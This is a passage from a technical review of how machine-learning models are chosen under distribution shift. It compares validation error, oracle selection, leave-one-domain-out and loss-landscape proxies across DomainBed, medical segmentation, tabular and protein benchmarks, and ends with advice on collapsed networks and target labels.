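Martin and Mahoney also found that combining the two measurements, by weighting $\alpha$ by scale, removed the reversal on SVHN. This did not carry over to the CIFAR-10 networks. The combined measure's correlation with accuracy was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of their six subgroups and 0.70 in the sixth, which is the opposite sign from every SVHN subgroup. They introduced $\alpha$ alone as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at the competition networks, so the results within subgroups need confirmation on networks that did not inform that choice.

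The relationship between training error and test error can also change direction. In the 10-layer subgroup with one batch size, networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.83. Two other SVHN subgroups showed no discernible trend. Training error is the first split in MD tree and one of the validation tree's four features, so a training-error threshold in the right range could still misdiagnose some kinds of network.

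### A test that would separate the explanations

For the corruption test, researchers could answer much of the question without training another network. They could give the validation tree the errors that the networks trained with wrong labels made on clean data, then score its diagnoses against the failure sources found on CIFAR-10-C. The difference between this result and the published one would show how much of the tree's failure came from applying thresholds set on clean data to errors on corrupted data.

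A broader test could use the collection by Schürholt and colleagues. Its ten groups of image models contain ResNets and Vision Transformers trained on four datasets, with width and the amount of training noise varied on a grid. Researchers would fix the order of the splits in a validation tree and a landscape tree, fit both trees on one group, and apply them to the others. They would test each tree with its original thresholds, with measurements converted to ranks within the new group, and with thresholds refitted on one labelled row of the grid. Networks that differ only in their random seed should all go in either the fitting set or the test set, because Unterthiner and colleagues warn that near-copies in both can make a rule look better than it is.

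The results should include each tree's accuracy on every group and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averages can hide failures and that a theory is only as strong as its worst result in the family of settings it is meant to explain. If ranks or one labelled row let the validation tree match the landscape tree even in its worst group, misplaced thresholds would explain the earlier gap. If the landscape tree stayed well ahead when both trees had the same help, its measurements would contain information about the failure source that the errors lack.

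## What selection by validation costs and whether substitutes do better

A model chosen by validation error is often only a few points less accurate on shifted data than the best model available, but it can also be one of the worst. The gap depends less on how hard the new data are than on whether the shift changes which models do best. Selecting models by their error on held-out domains or by measures of the loss landscape has not reliably done better than ordinary validation. Results are more promising for validation data that resemble the target, but they come from few studies.

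### The three selection rules of DomainBed

In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a source not used in training. For example, they may train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects and test on sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed built to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets of this kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that earlier comparisons were hard to trust because some researchers did not say how they had chosen their settings and might have used the test data to do so.

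DomainBed includes three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation:** hold out part of every training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave one domain out:** for each combination of settings, train one model per training domain, each time leaving that domain out and measuring accuracy on it. Choose the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrain on all the training domains.
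- **Oracle:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain.

Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, are drawn from a common distribution over domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the oracle as valid for comparing methods. They limited it to 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings.

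For every method and test domain, they trained models with 20 random combinations of settings and applied each rule to the results. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives the accuracy of plain training, which minimises the error over all the training domains together.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
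| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST (rotated digits) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS (four styles of image) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
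| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Models selected by validation accuracy scored 1.9 points lower on average than models selected by the oracle. Nearly all of this gap came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets, oracle-selected models scored only 0.4 points higher on average, and on Office-Home they scored slightly lower. That can happen because oracle selection used one sample of the test domain and scoring used another, and because oracle selection was limited to each model's final checkpoint.

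Leaving one domain out did worse than ordinary validation by an average of 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points came from Colored MNIST. In that dataset, a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain. The dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. Settings that suit one training domain may not suit two, which probably explains part of the failure. On the other six datasets, leaving one domain out did about 0.8 points worse on average.

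### Why plain training was hard to beat

Under each of the three selection rules, none of the other eight methods beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Changing the selection rule had a larger effect, moving plain training's accuracy from 63.8% to 68.9%.

The selection rule could also make a method look useful when it was not. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 70.2% with the oracle, 11.7 points higher than plain training, but 51.8% with training-domain validation, slightly lower than plain training. A researcher who tuned the method on test data would have reported a large gain that users without test labels could not obtain.

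On four datasets, plain training with ordinary validation also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspected that the gains came from a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They did not separate the effects of these causes, and they noted that the competing methods might improve with the same techniques. Their result covers the methods and networks of 2020, but anyone who proposes a training method should still, as they recommended, say how to choose its settings without test labels.

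### Unfamiliar combinations

Validation on a small unfamiliar sample can do worse than validation on familiar data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. For instance, a model trained on blue spheres and red cubes might have to recognise a blue cube.

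One study of more than 3,600 models on five datasets compared choosing checkpoints by accuracy on held-out images of familiar combinations with choosing them by accuracy on one combination excluded from training. On average, checkpoints chosen on familiar combinations had a test accuracy 9.26 points below the oracle, and those chosen on the excluded combination were 9.97 points below it.

These losses are not directly comparable with the 1.9 points in DomainBed. The oracle here picked the best checkpoint in each training run, not the best of several models, so the losses come from stopping at the wrong time. Validation on familiar combinations still missed much better checkpoints. Nearly all the models could reach almost perfect accuracy on those combinations, so validation scores probably differed little between checkpoints.

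The excluded combination may have been a poor guide because it was only one of many. A checkpoint that recognises blue cubes may still fail on large yellow cylinders. So validation data can be out-of-distribution and still not resemble the target. This may also be part of the problem with leaving one domain out.

### New hospitals

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, provide the clearest recent example of a poor choice of model. They trained models to outline lesions in breast ultrasound images from one collection and tested them on images from two other institutions. Some models were U-Nets, a standard design for this task, trained from scratch. Others were versions of DINOv2, a model pre-trained on 142 million natural images, with different numbers of parameters adapted to the task.

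The table gives Dice scores for six of the nine models. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

| Model | Validation data | BrEaST (new source) | BUS-UCLM (new source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| DINOv2, 590,209 parameters trained | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
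| DINOv2, only bias terms and output layer trained | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| DINOv2, 74,113 parameters trained | 0.757 | 0.717 | 0.709 |
| DINOv2, only output layer trained | 0.649 | 0.610 | 0.666 |

The residual U-Net has the highest validation score but trails the best model by 0.087 on one new source and 0.147 on the other. The top four models by validation score rank in exactly the opposite order on the new sources. The pool mixes pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, which probably explains the reversal.

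The validation set had only 54 images, and Kutlusan and Li also used it to decide when to stop training. Each score comes from a single training run. Repeating the run for one configuration changed its scores on shifted data by up to 0.013, so the small differences in the table may be noise, though the residual U-Net's losses are much larger than that.

Validation is less misleading when the choice is limited to versions of DINOv2. It selects the version with 590,209 trained parameters. On the new breast images, this version scores 0.020 and 0.040 lower than the one with only its bias terms and output layer trained. On the shifted sets for polyps in colonoscopy images, it scores 0.003 to 0.049 higher, and for skin lesions the two are nearly equal. Their average scores over all eight shifted test sets differ by only 0.002, which hides the lower scores on breast images.

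### More training data and later test data

A mismatch between validation and test data can matter more as the training set grows. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight tabular datasets, using between 10,000 and about ten million training examples. The tasks included predicting flight delays, cooking times and the weather. In most tasks, the test data came from a later period than the training data.

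They selected settings and stopping times using either a random validation sample from the training period or a validation set from after it. For flight delays, for example, they trained on 2016 to 2022, used 2023 for the later validation set and tested on 2024.

With small training sets, the two validation sets usually led to similar test results, but the choice began to matter at about one million examples. On the weather, flight and cooking tasks, neural networks selected on the random sample kept improving on data from the training period while getting worse on later data. Those selected on later data generally improved or stayed level on the test set. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, showed the same effect, but more mildly.

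Model size helps explain this. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 neural networks of different widths and found that larger networks did better on data from the training period, and that their advantage grew with more training data. On later data, going beyond about 100,000 parameters helped little on most tasks. Selecting models on a random validation sample therefore leads to larger networks as the data grow, although the extra size helps little on the test set.

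The divergence resembles the one in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with wrong labels, but the tabular results don't show that wrong labels caused it here. The threshold of one million examples comes from these eight tasks. When Rubachev and colleagues chose training periods less like the test period, the divergence appeared with smaller training sets.

### Selecting models for molecules and proteins

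*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether measurements of a trained network can replace validation when validation stops ranking models correctly. Nakai and colleagues' results on corrupted images left this question open. The newer study uses biological data, in which some shifts remove nearly all the information in the validation ranking.

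The molecular tasks were to predict how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells (Caco2) and how readily it dissolves in fat (lipophilicity). The protein tasks were to predict how well altered versions of two proteins work. Another task was to predict how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from the training data.

For each task, Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 simple neural networks with different learning rates, widths, depths and amounts of regularisation. They repeated this 20 or 30 times, with 48 new networks each time. Every network trained for 100 epochs, without early stopping, so the researchers applied each selection rule to the same finished models.

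Rank transfer, measured as Spearman's correlation between validation and test losses, was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks. It was 0.19 for unseen drugs, 0.01 for the protein amylase and −0.10 for Hydrophobic Core, the other protein task. Rank transfer was 0.72 even on one lipophilicity test designed to make validation fail, where validation compounds resembled those in training and test compounds were built on different molecular frameworks.

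A harder test set did not by itself make the validation ranking unreliable. Nagarsekar and colleagues rearranged the drug data so that the examples all the models found hard went into the test set and the easier ones into the validation set. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. The models mostly struggled with the same examples, so moving them to the test set raised every model's test error without changing the order much.

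Hydrophobic Core is different because every protein in the test set works better than any protein in training. The networks that did best on the test set were typically four times as wide as those chosen by validation, and their learning rates were about twice as high. Validation could not show that these settings would do better because its data came from the same range as the training set.

### Curvature and the activation proxy

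The study compared validation loss with two landscape measures. One was the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the training loss in its steepest direction. The other was a cheaper measure called the activation proxy, which needs only the outputs of the network's hidden units:

$$P=\max_B\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert A_{\ell,B}\rVert_F^2}{|B|\,w_\ell}.$$

Here $A_{\ell,B}$ contains the outputs of layer $\ell$ for a batch $B$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the number of units in that layer, and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The proxy is the average squared output of a unit, taken from the batch where that average is highest. The selection rule picks the network with the lowest proxy value.

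The idea comes from a bound on the curvature of the last layer. Let $R$ be the highest batch average of the squared length of the last hidden layer's output. For a network with one output and $m$ training examples, Nagarsekar and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{R}{m}\le\lVert \mathbf H_{\rm last}\rVert_F\le R,$$

where $\mathbf H_{\rm last}$ is the Hessian for the last layer's weights. The bound is correct but too wide to rank networks. With 1,000 training examples, a network with $R=1$ has a curvature between 0.001 and 1, and one with $R=100$ has a curvature between 0.1 and 100. The second network could therefore be the flatter one. The proxy also averages over layers and divides by their width, and neither step follows from the bound.

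The table gives the median squared error, on the test data, of the model each rule chose. Each task has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The pools exclude networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding.

| Task | Random choice | Validation loss | Activation proxy | Largest eigenvalue | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caco2, random split | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.349 | 0.369 | 0.335 |
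| Caco2, new frameworks | 0.519 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.502 | 0.445 |
| Lipophilicity, random split | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.411 | 0.425 | 0.396 |
| Lipophilicity, new frameworks | 0.546 | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.494 |
| Lipophilicity, designed mismatch | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.477 |
| Amylase | 2.51 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | 23.05 | 22.92 | 22.81 | 25.33 | 20.58 |
| Unseen drugs | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.667 |

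On the molecular tasks, selecting by validation error did better than a random choice and left a fairly small regret, and the proxy did about as well. On the protein tasks, validation error was about as good as a random choice, although the oracle shows that much better models were available. The proxy did not reliably find them. Selecting by the largest eigenvalue did much worse than a random choice on Hydrophobic Core, where networks with sharper solutions tended to have lower test errors.

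Combining validation with the proxy also gave mixed results. Nagarsekar and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and chose the one with the lowest sum of ranks. This produced a statistically significant but tiny improvement on the designed lipophilicity mismatch. On Hydrophobic Core, where validation had the most room for improvement, the combined rule did worse than validation alone in 20 of 30 repetitions and better in five.

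Using the proxy to guide the search for settings didn't solve the problem either. For lipophilicity prediction on molecules with new frameworks, it raised the rank correlation between predictions and measured values from 0.688 to 0.705 with one search method and from 0.685 to 0.701 with another. On Hydrophobic Core, it left the correlation almost unchanged with the first method and lowered it from 0.311 to 0.273 with the second. Searching longer helped on tasks where validation ranked models well, but not on Hydrophobic Core.

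Selecting by the proxy gave a model with lower error than selecting by validation in seven of ten artificial shifts of increasing severity. But its advantage did not grow steadily as validation became less reliable, so users could not rely on severity to decide when to switch to the proxy. The findings may not hold for large pre-trained models, because the networks tested were small and had no pre-training. Their errors on the molecular tasks were also well above the best published ones.

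### Why predicting the gap is not enough

On the molecular tasks, the proxy's rank correlation with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) was between about 0.16 and 0.35 among networks with similar learning rates and architectures. If the proxy and the gap are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.35 means that the proxy correctly orders about 62% of pairs of networks by their gaps.

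Even a perfect prediction of the gap can select the wrong model if the candidates' training losses differ, as in this invented example:

| Network | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Someone who chose the smallest gap would pick network C, which has the highest test loss. Network A has the largest gap and is still the best choice.

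A measure of the gap can select models when all the candidates have nearly the same training loss. Nakai and colleagues roughly met this condition by keeping only networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. When training losses vary, the predicted gap has to be added to the training loss, so it must be in the same units. A measure that only ranks the gaps doesn't give such a prediction. In the example, the networks rank 1, 2 and 3 by training loss and 3, 2 and 1 by gap. Each network's two ranks add up to 4, so the combined ranks give no reason to prefer any of them.

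Combining ranks may still help a little. Nagarsekar and colleagues tried it on four tasks without any validation data. Adding the proxy to the training loss lowered the median test error from 0.476 to 0.459 on Caco2 and from 0.543 to 0.507 on lipophilicity, both tested on new molecular frameworks. The improvement on Hydrophobic Core was negligible, from 22.87 to 22.84. They did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

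On Hydrophobic Core, the proxy's correlation with the gap was −0.30, so picking the lowest value favours networks with larger gaps. A user would have to know the direction of the relationship in advance, and learning it requires labelled data from the shifted distribution.

### How collapsed networks can score well

Before Nagarsekar and colleagues removed faulty networks, the proxy beat validation on amylase in all 20 repetitions and lowered the squared error by about 1.39. But the network it chose typically had 99.8% of its hidden units dead, meaning they output zero for every training example examined. Such a network predicts almost the same value for every protein.

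Both landscape measures give good scores to networks that collapse in this way. The proxy measures the size of the hidden units' outputs, so it falls to nearly zero when those units die. The largest eigenvalue can't fall below 2 in these networks, because the second derivative of squared error with respect to a constant added to every prediction is 2. Collapsed networks have a largest eigenvalue close to 2, so they look exceptionally flat.

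A constant prediction can also have a low squared error. Suppose three proteins have true values of 1, 2 and 3. A network that predicts 2 for all of them has a mean squared error of 0.67. Another network that predicts 3, 4 and 5 has an error of 4 but ranks the proteins perfectly. A biologist looking for the best protein could use the second network but not the first, because the first predicts the same value for all three.

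On amylase, the proxy's choice had a median error of 1.145, the same as predicting the training average, while validation chose networks with an error of about 2.54. Validation was not a good alternative even after the faulty networks were removed, since the predictions of the network it chose had an average rank correlation of only 0.011 with the true values.

The proxy's advantage depended on which networks the check excluded. When Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded only networks whose test predictions were exactly or almost exactly constant, the proxy kept its advantage by selecting networks with about 96% of their units dead. When they excluded every network with more than half its units dead, the advantage shrank from 1.39 to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. They set this threshold after seeing the amylase result, and it typically left only 11 of the 48 networks. The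 remaining advantage is therefore uncertain, but the original one clearly did not reflect useful selection.

### What a practitioner can do

Practitioners should choose validation data that differ from the training data in the same way as the target data do. For a model that will run next year, the latest available year is a better validation set than a random sample of all past years. For a model that will run in a new hospital, data from a hospital with similar patients and equipment are likely to be more useful than data from an arbitrary one. Validating on a left-out domain or a single excluded combination gave poor results, which shows that it is not enough for validation data to be unfamiliar to the model.

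The validation set may not need to be very large. Rubachev and colleagues deliberately strengthened the shifts, varied the later validation set from 5,000 to 40,000 examples, and found that neural networks gained little from the extra ones. The best use of later data is less clear for TabPFN, a pre-trained model that takes labelled rows as input and needs no separate training. Giving it the later rows as examples improved its predictions, but they could still get worse as more older rows were added.

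The most direct remedy is to label a small sample from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few cartoons. Suppose two models have error rates of 20% and 25% on the target, and both are wrong on 10% of cases. Choosing the model with fewer mistakes on this sample would pick the better one about 71% of the time with 30 labels, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400.

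The labelled target sample is less reliable when it is used to choose among many candidates. With 100 labels and errors around 25%, the best of 48 scores can be up to 12 points too good on average, according to the limit derived by Pintelas and Livieris. Using ordinary validation to pick a few finalists, and keeping the target labels for the last choice, can reduce this problem. The finalists should include different kinds of model, such as a pre-trained one and one trained from scratch, because a shortlist based on validation alone might exclude the best kind. If no target labels are available, estimates from unlabelled data can provide a warning, though they depend on their own assumptions.

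Researchers who publish a selection rule should report rank transfer along with regret, since a rule that works only when validation does adds little. Rank transfer is imprecise in a small pool of models. With ten models and no true relationship, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.33, so a value of 0.3 could easily be chance. Practitioners can't calculate rank transfer for an unlabelled target, but they can calculate it for an earlier shift of the same kind, such as from the year before last to last year.

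Checking for collapse requires no target labels. A developer can count dead units, look at how much the predictions vary and compare the model's validation error with that of a constant prediction. Any rule that favours low activity, low complexity, low curvature or a small gap needs this check. For classifiers, the equivalent warning sign is giving nearly every input the same class.

### What would show which substitute to trust

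A convincing test would use many real shifts, because repeating an experiment on one dataset mainly shows how a rule handles that shift. Nagarsekar and colleagues fixed their main comparison in advance, which makes it more trustworthy, but it covered only four combinations of task and split. A rule with an even chance of beating validation each time would win on all four about 6% of the time, and on at least seven of eight independent shifts about 3.5% of the time.

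The shifts should include some where validation ranks models well and some where it does not. Researchers should fix every selection rule, including the direction of each measurement and the check for collapse, before looking at the test results. The pool should include both pre-trained models and models trained from scratch. Researchers should report each rule's regret on every shift as well as the average.

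Each substitute should also be compared with spending the same effort on collecting labels. If a rule needs 100 labelled target examples, it should be compared with choosing the model that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples, and with adding them to the training data. A measure that uses no target data should have to beat ordinary validation, the training loss and a random choice. On Hydrophobic Core, choosing the network with the fewest parameters gave a median error of 22.08, lower than the 22.92 from validation. The rule did better only because the small networks it chose happened to have better values for other settings; the best networks were wider. A new selection rule could succeed by the same kind of luck, and only results on further shifts would show this.
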